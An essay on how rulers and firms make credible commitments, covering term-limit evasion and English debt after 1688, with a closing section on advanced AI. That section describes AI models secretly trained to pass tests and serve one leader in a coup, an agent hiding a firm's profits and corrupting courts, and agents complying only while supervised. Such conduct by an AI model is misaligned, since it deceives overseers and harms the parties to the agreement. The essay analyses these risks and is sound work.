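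Levinson argues that people keep to a constitution because they would lose a lot by replacing it and would need others to cooperate. Suppose the existing rules are worth 40 to the losers of an election and rules they wrote themselves would be worth 60, but they would lose 30 in the fight to impose them. Fighting would leave them with 30, so they will complain about the result but accept it. Their opponents would also lose by fighting, so they too have a reason to prefer an imperfect constitution to none.

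The prospect of future elections also helps. Parties that expect to take turns in office may all want independent courts, because each will need protection when it is out of power. Levinson thinks these mechanisms probably protect procedures better than particular policies. This seems plausible, since people who lose on one policy may still need the procedures to win on the next.

But the powerful can lose their reasons for obeying a constitution. A party that no longer expects to lose doesn't need the courts to protect it in opposition, and a group that could easily win a civil war has less reason to accept the present rules. Levinson argues that a constitution constrains the powerful when enough people still need one another, and that its legal strength can't fully replace that need.

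### What a believable commitment costs

*Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) describes three trade-offs that governments face when they try to bind themselves with rules. The most basic is that the more credible a commitment is, the less likely a government is to make it. If many people have to agree before a government can break a commitment, the same people usually have to agree before it can make one. A government that can adopt a rule without their agreement can normally repeal it the same way.

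In 1985, the US Congress passed a law that was supposed to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. Congress exempted important programmes from the cuts, postponed the targets in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990. The 1991 deficit was about $265 billion. A stricter law might have worked better, but it would have been harder to pass.

Sánchez-Cuenca sees two ways around this trade-off. Lawmakers can adopt a rule by a simple majority and require a larger one to repeal it, as many constitution-makers have done. They can also act during a crisis, when broad agreement is easier to reach than later. But Rappaport and McGinnis objected to unequal majorities, and Elster doubted that framers are calm in a crisis.

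Timing creates another trade-off, because a government most needs a commitment when it is under pressure, but by then the pressure may determine what it commits to. Sánchez-Cuenca imagines a government that wants to stop subsidising mines that lose money. If it acts early, it can put the decision under European competition rules and stick to it. If it waits until the miners strike, they may demand a binding promise that the subsidies will continue. This develops Przeworski and Limongi's objection, which Elster thought was true of some commitments but not all. Sánchez-Cuenca agrees that experience can help, since a king who knows that he will be tempted to seize property in wartime can give up the power to do so in peacetime.

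The last trade-off arises when a government delegates a decision to somebody else. An agent under tight control will give in to the same temptations as the government, but one with real independence may use it against the government. In 1934 Congress gave the president power for three years to cut tariffs by up to half, because its own members found it hard to resist local industries. A Democratic congressman assured his colleagues that they could always take the power back, and a Republican complained that Congress was abdicating. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks both exaggerated, since the president had real freedom for three years but Congress could refuse to renew it. A three-year delegation wouldn't be enough for a promise that has to last for decades.

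### Character, habit and reputation

People often keep promises that nobody could force them to keep. Václav Havel's Civil Forum gave up seats in parliament when it could have written an election law in its own favour. The law professor Josh Chafetz, in a reply to Levinson, criticises him for concentrating too much on material interests. Chafetz thinks some Americans obey the constitution partly because they feel morally obliged to accept what the community has decided, an idea he traces to Aristotle.

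He is surely right that such motives exist, and the inequality can include them. Let $M$ be how much the promiser would mind breaking its word. The ruler in the earlier example keeps his promise in the later period if $M$ is at least 976. Some people have consciences that strong, but others can't see $M$, and a ruler who has no scruples will claim to have them. Years of honest behaviour are only weak evidence of scruples, because a ruler who faced a penalty of 210 for taking 100 would have behaved honestly even without them. His record is stronger evidence if he passed up chances to cheat when nobody could have punished him.

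Even a ruler with excellent character will eventually leave office. A type shift is a change in the promiser's aims or personnel that makes today's good intentions a poor guide to tomorrow's. If each new leader has a 90% chance of being honourable, the chance that five in a row are honourable is 59%. An organisation can try to choose leaders for their integrity, but the people who choose them may change too. Character can therefore bind a particular person, but it is a weak basis for an open-ended promise by an office or company.

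Reputation is different because it depends on other people, though not on a judge or a police force. Milgrom, North and Weingast show that a person's reputation in a whole community can keep him honest even if he seldom meets the same partner twice. But the others have to learn how he behaved, and they must be able to withhold something he values if he behaved badly. In the inequality, reputation is part of $V$.

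Habits can also last a long time, since officials tend to follow established rules without working out whether breaking them would be worthwhile. Habits may be enough to resist ordinary temptations, but they give less protection against a ruler who gains a new kind of power. His officials will have no habits for dealing with it, and he may be able to replace those who object.

### When nobody can bind the strongest

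With all these terms included, an actor won't keep a promise if, at some point before the promise expires, it is still able to break it and

$$G > \min(qL, D) + V + M$$

Others have no good reason to believe a promise if they expect the power holder to break it. That expectation can differ by promise and over time, so the same actor may be trustworthy about small matters and not about large ones.

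Weaker parties can bind an actor stronger than any one of them by acting together, as the merchants could against Bruges and the captains can against Myerson's ruler. This no longer works if the actor gains decisive capability, an advantage so large that no other actor or coalition could stop it. Penalties that depend on force then have little effect, and the actor can dismiss or ignore any judge.

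A ruler whom no army could defeat might still depend on farmers who would plant less if he robbed them. If he can't force them to work, he can credibly promise not to take anything worth less than the harvests he would lose. If he can force them, or can do without them, only his own character or a physical limit can restrain him. Sánchez-Cuenca gives the example of Hernán Cortés, who sank his boats so that neither he nor his men could retreat from Mexico. But a physical limit may not last if the actor keeps growing stronger, as when a conqueror later acquires a shipyard and can leave.

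A ruler needs help before he is strong enough to break his promises with impunity, and people who foresee that he will break them can refuse to help. Myerson uses this argument to explain why tyrants such as Stalin, who terrorised their own courtiers, should be rare. On his account, their early supporters must have failed to foresee how they would rule. Some probably did fail to foresee it, but others may have seen the danger and supported them anyway because they feared a rival more.

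## How often have rulers kept to limits they accepted?

People who expect a ruler to break his promises can refuse to help him, and English lenders had good reason to refuse the early Stuart kings. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but made the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. In 1624 the Crown cut the rate to 8%, and it paid nothing more until 1628. Few people would lend willingly on such terms, so the Stuarts raised most of their loans under threat. Creditors couldn't rely on the courts either, because the king paid the judges, and James I and his son Charles I each dismissed a chief justice for ruling against the Crown.

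### England after 1688

In 1688 James II's opponents drove him from the throne, and Parliament offered it to William of Orange and his wife Mary on new terms. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that these terms made the government's promises to lenders credible. Only Parliament could raise taxes, and it could check how the government spent them. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament began to set aside a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan, and the king needed Parliament's consent to change a loan's terms. Parliament had a reason to refuse, because it represented the wealthy, who would lose most from a default.

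William accepted this partly because he wanted to fight France and Parliament agreed to provide the money. He also knew that parliamentary forces had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II. He therefore needed Parliament, which enforced the limits, and couldn't easily dismiss it. In 1694 the government added another safeguard by letting the subscribers to a new loan form the Bank of England, which then handled the government's borrowing. If the government had stopped paying the Bank interest, the Bank would have had to stop payments, so a government that defaulted on its old debts would have struggled to use its latest loan.

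The table gives North and Weingast's figures for government debt, with the interest rate on long-term loans from about the same time.

| Year | Debt (£ million) | Interest on new long-term loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | None (6–30% on short-term loans) |
| 1695 | 8.4 | 8% and 14% (1694) |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1710 | 21.4 | 6.25% (1707) |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | 51.4 | 3% (1731) |

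Heavy borrowing normally pushes interest rates up, but here rates fell while the debt grew almost seventeenfold in nine years. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, dispute this. They find that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars, and that they moved with Dutch rates. They also find that Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. In an earlier paper, which reused North and Weingast's title, they found that the extra interest lenders demanded for the risk of lending to Britain rose after the revolution.

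North and Weingast's own figures partly support the critics on timing. The government was still paying 8% on a loan in 1698, and it didn't borrow at 4%, the rate the Dutch had paid before the revolution, until 1728. Starting the comparison at 14% also exaggerates the fall in rates, because Parliament approved one loan at 14% and another at 8% in the same month of 1694. The growth of the debt is harder for the critics to dismiss. People lent the government far more than any Stuart king had borrowed, although this may show confidence in Parliament's new taxes as much as in the government's good faith.

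Lenders also had to consider whether Parliament itself would rob them. North and Weingast think this had become difficult because the Crown had to propose any spending, Parliament had to approve it, and neither controlled the courts. But Stasavage (2007) finds in *Partisan politics and public debt* that the government's credibility depended more directly on which party held power. It became secure only in 1715, when the Whigs began a long period of dominance. He explains elsewhere that many creditors belonged to the Whig coalition, whose leaders could get its members to vote together. In his book, he doubts that France would have gained credibility by copying English institutions early, because its political factions were balanced differently.

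The two criticisms are largely compatible. The settlement of 1688 let Parliament hold the king to his word, but lenders couldn't be sure it would until their allies controlled Parliament. By then the long war with France had also ended, which made every government loan less risky.

### Presidents at the end of their terms

Presidential term limits allow a much broader count, because many countries have them and it is clear when a president's last term should end. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) looked at nearly all the countries whose constitutions have limited presidential terms since 2000. They listed every year up to August 2018 in which a president's last permitted term was due to end, a total of 234 cases in 106 countries. They used news reports and academic studies to find out what each president did.

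They had to use some judgement about what counts as an attempt to stay in office. They included any formal step, such as an amendment bill or a court case. Without one, they considered whether the president had done anything concrete and whether the proposal had caused unrest. Frederick Chiluba of Zambia counts, because his side intimidated opponents and he abandoned his bill only the day before it was due in parliament. Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina doesn't count, because she never took up her supporters' suggestion of a third term.

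They counted 60 attempts, or about one for every four cases, and 40 of them succeeded. They estimate that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their term made an attempt, and about half did outside the strongest democracies.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
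| Install a successor and control him | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. China's government routinely violates the constitution's free-speech clause without amending it, but Xi Jinping's allies amended the constitution in 2018 so that he could stay in office. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that rulers treat term limits differently because a breach is easy to see. The clarity of the limit affected how presidents tried to stay, but most of the attempts still succeeded.

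Sixteen presidents proposed to abolish the limit, and all of them succeeded. Fifteen asked for one more term, and eleven of them failed. The difference probably comes from how strong the presidents were, not from voters and legislators finding the smaller request more objectionable. A president strong enough to abolish the limit will usually do so, which leaves weaker presidents to ask for less.

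### Who stopped them

Of the fifteen presidents who tried to amend the constitution and failed, twelve met popular resistance. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own large party and two opposition groups, because two former presidents also wanted to run again. After the Senate approved the change, protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, and one protester died in the riots. The Catholic Church also opposed the plan, and Cartes first announced in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción that he was giving up. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned down the parliament building, and the army then forced out Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years.

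Resistance in Malawi was more peaceful. In 2002 President Bakili Muluzi used bribery and his party's youth militia to win support for abolishing the presidential term limit, but he fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority he needed. Eight members of his party had campaigned against him. He then asked for just one extra term, but by then churches, foreign donors and business leaders had joined the opposition, and his bill never got out of committee.

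In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against him. Party members have a selfish reason to enforce a limit, because none of them can become president until the current one leaves. They resemble the captains in Myerson's model, who protect one another's rewards.

Courts did much less, and only Colombia's successfully blocked an amendment. It had allowed Álvaro Uribe a second term in 2005, but in 2010 it stopped a referendum on a third, and he left office despite approval ratings that some reports put at 90%. In 2009, Niger's constitutional court tried to block Mamadou Tandja's planned referendum to give himself three more years. The constitution declared the limit unamendable, and the court ruled against him, but Tandja replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held the referendum. West African governments suspended Niger from their regional organisation, the United States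 and the European Union froze aid, and in February 2010 the army overthrew him.

Courts more often helped presidents stay. Versteeg and colleagues find that courts played some part in 30% of the successful attempts. In Burundi, the constitutional court ruled that Pierre Nkurunziza's first term didn't count toward the term limit because he had been elected by parliament rather than by voters. The court's vice-president had fled the country shortly before, saying he had received death threats.

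A favourable court ruling doesn't always keep a president in office. Senegal's court let Abdoulaye Wade run again in 2012 because his first term had begun under an earlier constitution, but angry voters elected Macky Sall instead. In 2024 the country's constitutional council overturned Sall's attempt to postpone an election, and he left office that April. Courts have had at least one more success, then, since Versteeg and colleagues finished counting.

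### A more favourable study

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, are more optimistic. They examined 352 leaders since 1875 who had served until their limit, of whom 89 tried to stay longer and 71 succeeded. Among the 160 who had taken office in a democracy, 15 overstayed, compared with 56 of the other 192. Ginsburg and colleagues conclude that term limits work surprisingly well in democracies.

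The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions. About a quarter of the leaders in each study tried to stay in office, or a third on Versteeg and colleagues' narrower count, and the attempts in the older study succeeded more often. The studies differ in tone partly because Ginsburg and colleagues see a term limit as a default rule that a leader with enough support may legitimately change, so they worry less about the 29 leaders who stayed by amending the constitution than about the other 42.

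Their view may be right as an account of democracy, but it suggests that these limits are a weak form of self-binding. Ginsburg and colleagues themselves describe a term limit as a precommitment by which a country restricts its ability to keep a popular leader. If a popular leader can remove the limit when it would force him out, it has failed as a precommitment, even if the removal was legal.

Leaders who overstay run a risk. Ginsburg and colleagues found that 20 of the 71 leaders who overstayed later lost power through coups or other irregular means, compared with 21 of the 281 who left on time. Some of this difference may be due to the countries rather than the decision to stay, since coups are more common where constitutions are weak.

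### Honduras

The Honduran constitution of 1982 limited presidents to one four-year term. It declared both this limit and the article protecting it unamendable. This ruled out repealing the protection first and then the limit, a method lawyers have debated elsewhere. Under Article 239, any official who proposed changing the limit would immediately lose office and be barred from holding another for ten years.

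In 2009 the supreme court and the army enforced Honduras's ban on presidential re-election. President Manuel Zelaya wanted to ask voters whether they wanted a later referendum on revising the constitution. He pointed out that the referendum would be held on the day the country elected his successor, so he couldn't benefit from it. His opponents saw the plan as a first step towards re-election. Soldiers took him out of the country, and Congress replaced him.

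Six years later, the court's constitutional chamber set the limit aside. A former president, Rafael Callejas, and fifteen members of Congress had argued that it violated free speech, equality and the right to take part in politics. The judges agreed, reasoning that Honduras had ratified human rights treaties before 1982, so the framers had no right to adopt a clause that conflicted with them. They also thought the clause was no longer proportionate, partly because the country had held ten successful elections since then. Every attempt to amend the clause had failed, but the judges were still able to set it aside by ruling that it had never been valid.

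By then Congress had replaced four of the five judges in the constitutional chamber, which enforced the limit. It dismissed them in December 2012, when its president was Juan Orlando Hernández, who became president of Honduras in 2014. The ruling let him run again in 2017, and he won a disputed election. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised that there is no human right to indefinite re-election, but Hernández was already near the end of his second term.

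### El Salvador

El Salvador's 1983 constitution barred presidents from serving consecutive terms and declared the principle of alternation in the presidency unamendable. It also obliged citizens to enforce that principle by revolting if anyone violated it.

In El Salvador, the main legal enforcer of the ban on consecutive presidential terms was the constitutional court. In May 2021 a new assembly, in which President Nayib Bukele's allies had a large majority, dismissed all five of the court's judges on its first day. That September their replacements ruled that Bukele could seek a second consecutive term, and in February 2024 he won it with about 85% of the vote.

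Amending the constitution still required the approval of two successive assemblies, with an election between them. That election gave voters a chance to remove legislators who had supported a bad change. In January 2025 Bukele's allies completed a reform that let three-quarters of a single assembly amend the constitution without waiting for an election. On 31 July they used the new procedure to abolish the limit, by 57 votes to 3. They also lengthened the presidential term from five years to six and brought the next election forward to 2027.

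The assembly thus changed the procedure first and then the protected rule. No independent court remained to object, and most of the citizens required by the constitution to revolt had voted for the president.

### Do limits bind, or do the willing accept them?

Even a high rate of compliance wouldn't prove that limits work. Of 200 presidents, 100 might leave willingly after two terms while the other 100 would stay if they could. If only the willing ones accept limits, every limited president will leave on time, although the limits have made no difference. Ginsburg and colleagues' compliance figures leave out 206 leaders who served fixed terms with no limit on how many they could serve, and some may have avoided a limit because they meant to stay.

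The better record of democracies raises the same doubt. Democracies may choose leaders who are more willing to leave, or their leaders may expect voters and rivals to punish them for staying. Ginsburg and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

England's kings also accepted limits more readily when they needed something in return. In the 1630s new customs duties almost covered Charles I's expenses, and he governed without calling Parliament. William accepted Parliament's terms when he needed money for a war. This suggests that rulers who accept limits may be those who already depend on other people, and that the limits may partly reflect that dependence.

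But selection can also make limits look weaker than they are. A president who expects to fail may never try to stay, and the studies then count him as an ordinary retirement. The attempts come mostly from presidents who think they can succeed, so a success rate of 67% or 80% overstates how easily an average president could stay.

The best evidence that limits can bind comes from leaders who wanted to stay and couldn't. Ginsburg and colleagues' study counted 18 of them, and Versteeg and colleagues' counted 20. Because these leaders wanted to stay, good character can't explain why they left. Some might have lost power anyway, though. Compaoré's opponents were tired of him after 27 years, and his proposed amendment may have affected when they acted more than whether they did.

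Several limits that rulers had personally agreed to in a bargain have failed. The 1997 agreement that ended Tajikistan's civil war limited the president to a single seven-year term, so that the Islamist opposition would have a chance at the office. President Emomali Rahmon won a referendum in 2003 that allowed him two more terms, and another in 2016 that abolished the limit.

Evo Morales of Bolivia reportedly promised in 2008 that he wouldn't run again in 2014, which helped win approval for his new constitution. He ran anyway, after a court agreed that his term under the old constitution didn't count toward the limit in the new one. In 2016 he lost a referendum on allowing him a further term. The next year the constitutional tribunal removed the limit, arguing that the framers had never really wanted it and had accepted it only as a political compromise, though his opponents had relied on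 that compromise. Morales resigned in 2019 after a disputed election, mass protests and a call from the head of the army to step down.

### Which limits last

Making a limit unamendable seems to help little by itself. Niger, Honduras and El Salvador all had unamendable limits that failed, while Colombia's amendable limit survived in 2010 even though Uribe had already loosened it once. High thresholds don't help much against a dominant ruler either. Rwanda required three-quarters of both chambers and a referendum to change its limit, and Paul Kagame's supporters won the referendum with 98% of the vote. In Togo, a four-fifths threshold in the legislature hindered politicians who wanted to restore term limits.

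Term limits have lasted longer where people had already enforced them. Mass protests stopped a Costa Rican president from overstaying in 1889, and Ginsburg and colleagues find only one later leader there who overstayed, through a constitutional amendment. In the Philippines, several attempts to overstay have failed since a popular uprising removed Ferdinand Marcos in 1986. Venezuela, where nobody effectively enforced the limits in the late nineteenth century, had more overstays than any other country in their study. Later presidents may expect resistance after a successful defence of the limits, though such defences may also be more likely in countries that were already better at resisting.

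An enforcer outside the country can help if the ruler can't replace it. In 2018 the Caribbean Court of Justice, Guyana's highest court of appeal, upheld a term limit that the country's own judges had struck down. The case was a fairly easy test because the person who stood to benefit, Bharrat Jagdeo, was no longer president.

The limit's design may also matter. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that ambitious presidents are more likely to obey a limit that lets them return after a term out of office. The danger is that they will rule through a stand-in, as Vladimir Putin did through Dmitry Medvedev from 2008 to 2012. But in Versteeg and colleagues' study, four of the six presidents who tried this failed, so a leader can lose control even by leaving office temporarily.

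Popular leaders remain the hardest to restrain. Protesters and rival politicians stopped most of the presidents who tried and failed to stay in power, but they have less reason to act, and less chance of success, when most people want the president to stay. A term limit is supposed to hold in exactly that situation. In El Salvador, voters were supposed to enforce the limit, but many of them wanted the president to stay. Uribe is the main exception, since he was extremely popular and still obeyed a court. He also chose not to call an assembly to write a new constitution, an option the court had left open.

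## Could advanced AI leave a promise-maker with no one to enforce the promise?

Uribe obeyed a court, but many of the other presidents who failed to stay in office, such as Chiluba and Compaoré, could no longer find people willing to help them. Rulers and companies have always depended on people who can refuse, and advanced AI could end that dependence by doing their work without refusing.

### Soldiers, officials and staff

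Anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to fight and officials to carry out policy. In August 1991, for example, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled the systems could manage without those people.

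A head of state might do this openly, by replacing troops and civil servants with AI systems that obey him alone. He would then not need the captains who restrain the ruler in Myerson's model. He may not have to replace the whole army. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, as long as other forces stayed out of it.

Before people give a system weapons, they can object to its loyalties only if they know about them. The head of an AI company could have its models trained to behave normally in tests and to serve him when a real opportunity came. Armies and ministries might then buy the models in good faith. Because AI systems help develop later ones, a secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors.

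Davidson and colleagues also worry that a small group could keep the strongest models for itself and use them to plan strategy, break into computer networks and design weapons while everyone else had weaker ones.

A company's staff can enforce its promises too. An engineer who discovers that the company is breaking a safety pledge can resign or tell the press. If AI systems do most of the research, the company needs fewer engineers, and those who remain may know less about what it is doing. The table applies the same reasoning to other enforcers.

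| Enforcer | What it can do now | How AI could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | Refuse orders or change sides | Obedient machines take over their work |
| Officials and company staff | Resign, obstruct or leak | AI systems do their jobs and watch for leaks |
| Courts and regulators | Order a penalty | The promiser has better legal AI, or enough force to ignore them |
| Voters and protesters | Strike, march or vote against the ruler | Surveillance improves, and the economy needs fewer workers |
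| Lenders, customers and suppliers | Withhold money, trade or parts | The promiser can make what it used to buy |
| Rival states | Impose sanctions or fight | The promiser gains a large military lead |

In the enforcement inequality discussed earlier, obedient soldiers make a penalty less likely and a judge easier to dismiss, while self-sufficiency reduces the value of future trade. AI could also raise the gain from breaking a promise, since there would be more wealth to keep.

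Many things would have to go wrong before all these enforcers failed. Robots take time to build, armies test their equipment, and a government can buy AI from several competing suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. AI could also make some enforcers stronger. Human soldiers have often carried out illegal orders, and AI systems trained to refuse them might be more dependable. Much therefore depends on whom or what developers train these systems to obey.

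### Two firms that agree to share

AI could undermine a promise even if nobody plans a coup. O'Keefe's *Law-Following AI 3* (2022) considers agreements that companies or states make before advanced AI is developed about what they will do afterwards. A company or state can act only through its agents, such as employees, soldiers and, increasingly, AI systems. If those agents will break the law whenever doing so helps the company or state, the other parties have little reason to trust it to keep the agreement.

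O'Keefe imagines two leading AI firms, X and Y, that agree to split the profits from advanced AI and adopt the same minimum safety measures. Neither would then need to rush. To see why X might still refuse, suppose, using invented numbers, that the first firm to succeed will earn 1,000 and each has an even chance of being first. If they race, there is a 20% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing, so each can expect 400 on average. If they share the profits and take more care, the risk falls to 5% and each can expect 475.

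Suppose X would pay honestly but expects Y to hide 60% of its profits. X would get 500 if it won and 200 if Y won. After allowing for accidents, that averages about 333, so X would do better to race. The deal is worth signing only if X expects Y to hide less than about 32%. If both firms intend to cheat, the winner again keeps most of the money, so both still have their original reason to hurry.

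Y's AI agent could hide the money fairly simply. Its goal is to maximise the value of Y's shares, so it creates a second agent that earns money elsewhere and posts cheques to Y's shareholders. Because the money never passes through Y, X would find it hard to recover even after discovering the scheme. Y's agent might also corrupt the legal process, so that X could not enforce a good claim at any reasonable cost. All this could happen without orders from Y's directors, who may have signed sincerely but be unable to stop an agent that pursues the goal they gave it.

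The same problem affects states. Two countries might agree not to race, or one might give up military AI in return for another's protection. O'Keefe compares the second bargain to Ukraine's decision to give up its post-Soviet nuclear arsenal in return for security assurances, which Russia later violated.

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe's remedy is for both firms to use only AI agents that obey the law. Their agreement would have six terms:

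1. Every sufficiently advanced agent that either firm trains, deploys or benefits from will follow the law.
2. A neutral third party, bound to confidentiality, may inspect the agents and how the firms develop them.
3. Each firm will tell its agents to assume that the agreement binds them.
4. Each firm will generally make all its agents give full effect to the agreement.
5. In a dispute between the firms, neither will use AI to its advantage unless the other has free and equal access to it.
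6. If the wording is ambiguous, the reading that restricts the agents and their owners more will apply.

The agreement includes the instruction to the agents because ordinary contract law may not bind them. The rule on disputes protects a firm whose partner develops far better AI lawyers. O'Keefe doubts that the agreement would be watertight, but X would have more reason to sign it because law-following agents couldn't send secret cheques or bribe a judge.

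*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea for agents that can do computer-based work as well as human experts. Such an agent would be loyal to its user only within the law, so it would refuse an illegal order. Agents that replaced soldiers and officials would then have the power of refusal that Davidson and colleagues fear losing. The law would impose duties on these agents without giving them the full rights of a person.

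Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts that the law could treat agents this way but doubts that training can make them reliably obedient. An agent might comply during testing and stop when supervision weakens. An inspector who sees only good behaviour couldn't easily tell it from an honest one.

The law may also be bad. A reader of O'Keefe's post pointed out that a law-following system in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis. The reader also asked which country's law an agent should follow when it works across borders, and O'Keefe replied that nobody was close to settling this. Requiring AI to follow the law works best against someone who has to break the law to get what he wants, and less well against a ruler who controls the legislature and the courts. El Salvador's assembly used a legal procedure to abolish Bukele's term limit, and law-following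 officials would presumably have helped it.

Whoever controls the training can also undo it. Y could let the inspector approve a law-following agent and retrain it the next day, much as a legislature can repeal a two-thirds rule before repealing the law that rule protects. Y could also train another agent in secret. The inspector would therefore have to check every update, know about every large training run, and be someone Y can't dismiss. Law-following AI can help an outside enforcer hold Y to its promise, but it doesn't remove the need for one.

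### What still restrains the strongest

All of this would matter less if no developer could get far ahead of the rest. In late November 2026, the best public models from the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, both scored 174 on the same capabilities index, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The leader varies across other tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put Astra first on tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

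Even models that anyone can download aren't far behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a public Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model was 177 days behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months, in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. These comparisons cover only public models, and a developer may have had a stronger private one for some time.

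Developers also depend on money, chips and electricity. Parekh puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $895 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, about eleven years of each company's current revenue. A company with commitments this large needs its lenders and suppliers to keep cooperating, so they could insist that it honour its promises to others, much as the merchants did in Bruges. But they may not want to. Investors mainly want to get paid, and a safety pledge that slows the company down could make that less likely.

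Governments can also restrain a promise-maker by restricting its access to chips. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption in semiconductor supply. But Stewart also cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, so export controls can be evaded. A country that makes its own chips and runs its own power stations would be harder still for outsiders to restrain.

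Nuclear weapons would let a weaker state threaten a much stronger one. A country with a large lead in AI would still risk nuclear retaliation if it attacked a nuclear power, unless its AI could find hidden submarines or stop incoming missiles. That risk is a strong reason to doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become decisive between major powers. But nuclear deterrence does little to enforce ordinary promises. Nobody would believe a threat of nuclear war over unpaid profits, and deterrence doesn't protect citizens from their own government.

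Companies face a more practical restraint, because their staff, bank accounts and data centres are in some state's territory. A government can arrest directors or cut off the power. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, although developers had no formal agreement to slow down. State power is probably the best reason to think that a company acting alone couldn't escape its enforcers soon. That reason doesn't apply if the government itself is making the promise, or if the government comes to rely on the company too heavily to punish it.

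### How close is anyone in late 2026?

No public evidence shows that any company or state has decisive capability, and today's best public models still have clear weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. The evidence on how fast models are improving is more worrying.

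The evaluation organisation METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

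Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from both more computing power and better algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms also takes experiments, which AI labour can't fully replace. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times faster than they would without AI, and warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

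Davidson, who co-wrote the report on coups, is more cautious. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he accepts that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the speed-up, and he calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, "far from inevitable". METR saw no sign that a serious bottleneck would arise in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident of this.

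Whether faster research produces a decisive lead depends partly on whether rivals speed up as well. Suppose one developer is three months ahead, and both have been progressing at the same rate. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year the follower will need fifteen months to reach the point the leader has reached by then. If both double their pace, the follower will need only six weeks. The nearly equal scores of Anthropic and OpenAI fit the second case better, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes coding agents speeding up its own research too, although the agents perform unevenly.

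People outside the companies may not be able to tell when this changes. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is hard to see from public models but much clearer when unreleased ones are included. Even full access doesn't settle every question. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

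### While others can still refuse

A developer that needs investors, chips and electricity can lose all three if it breaks its word. A rival can therefore rely on some of the developer's promises now, provided that they must be kept while others can still enforce them. If the developer agrees to let inspectors watch its training runs and then locks them out, the rival can end the deal and resume competing, and the developer's lenders and government can respond while they still have power over it. A promise to share profits in ten years doesn't protect the rival in this way, because by the time the developer breaks it, the rival may have given up its own research and have nothing left to withhold.

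X also has the most influence before it stops competing, because Y no longer needs its cooperation after that. The same applies to governments that allow a new data centre and to engineers who agree to train a model. They can ask for safeguards as a condition of helping, but safeguards are harder to obtain once they have helped.

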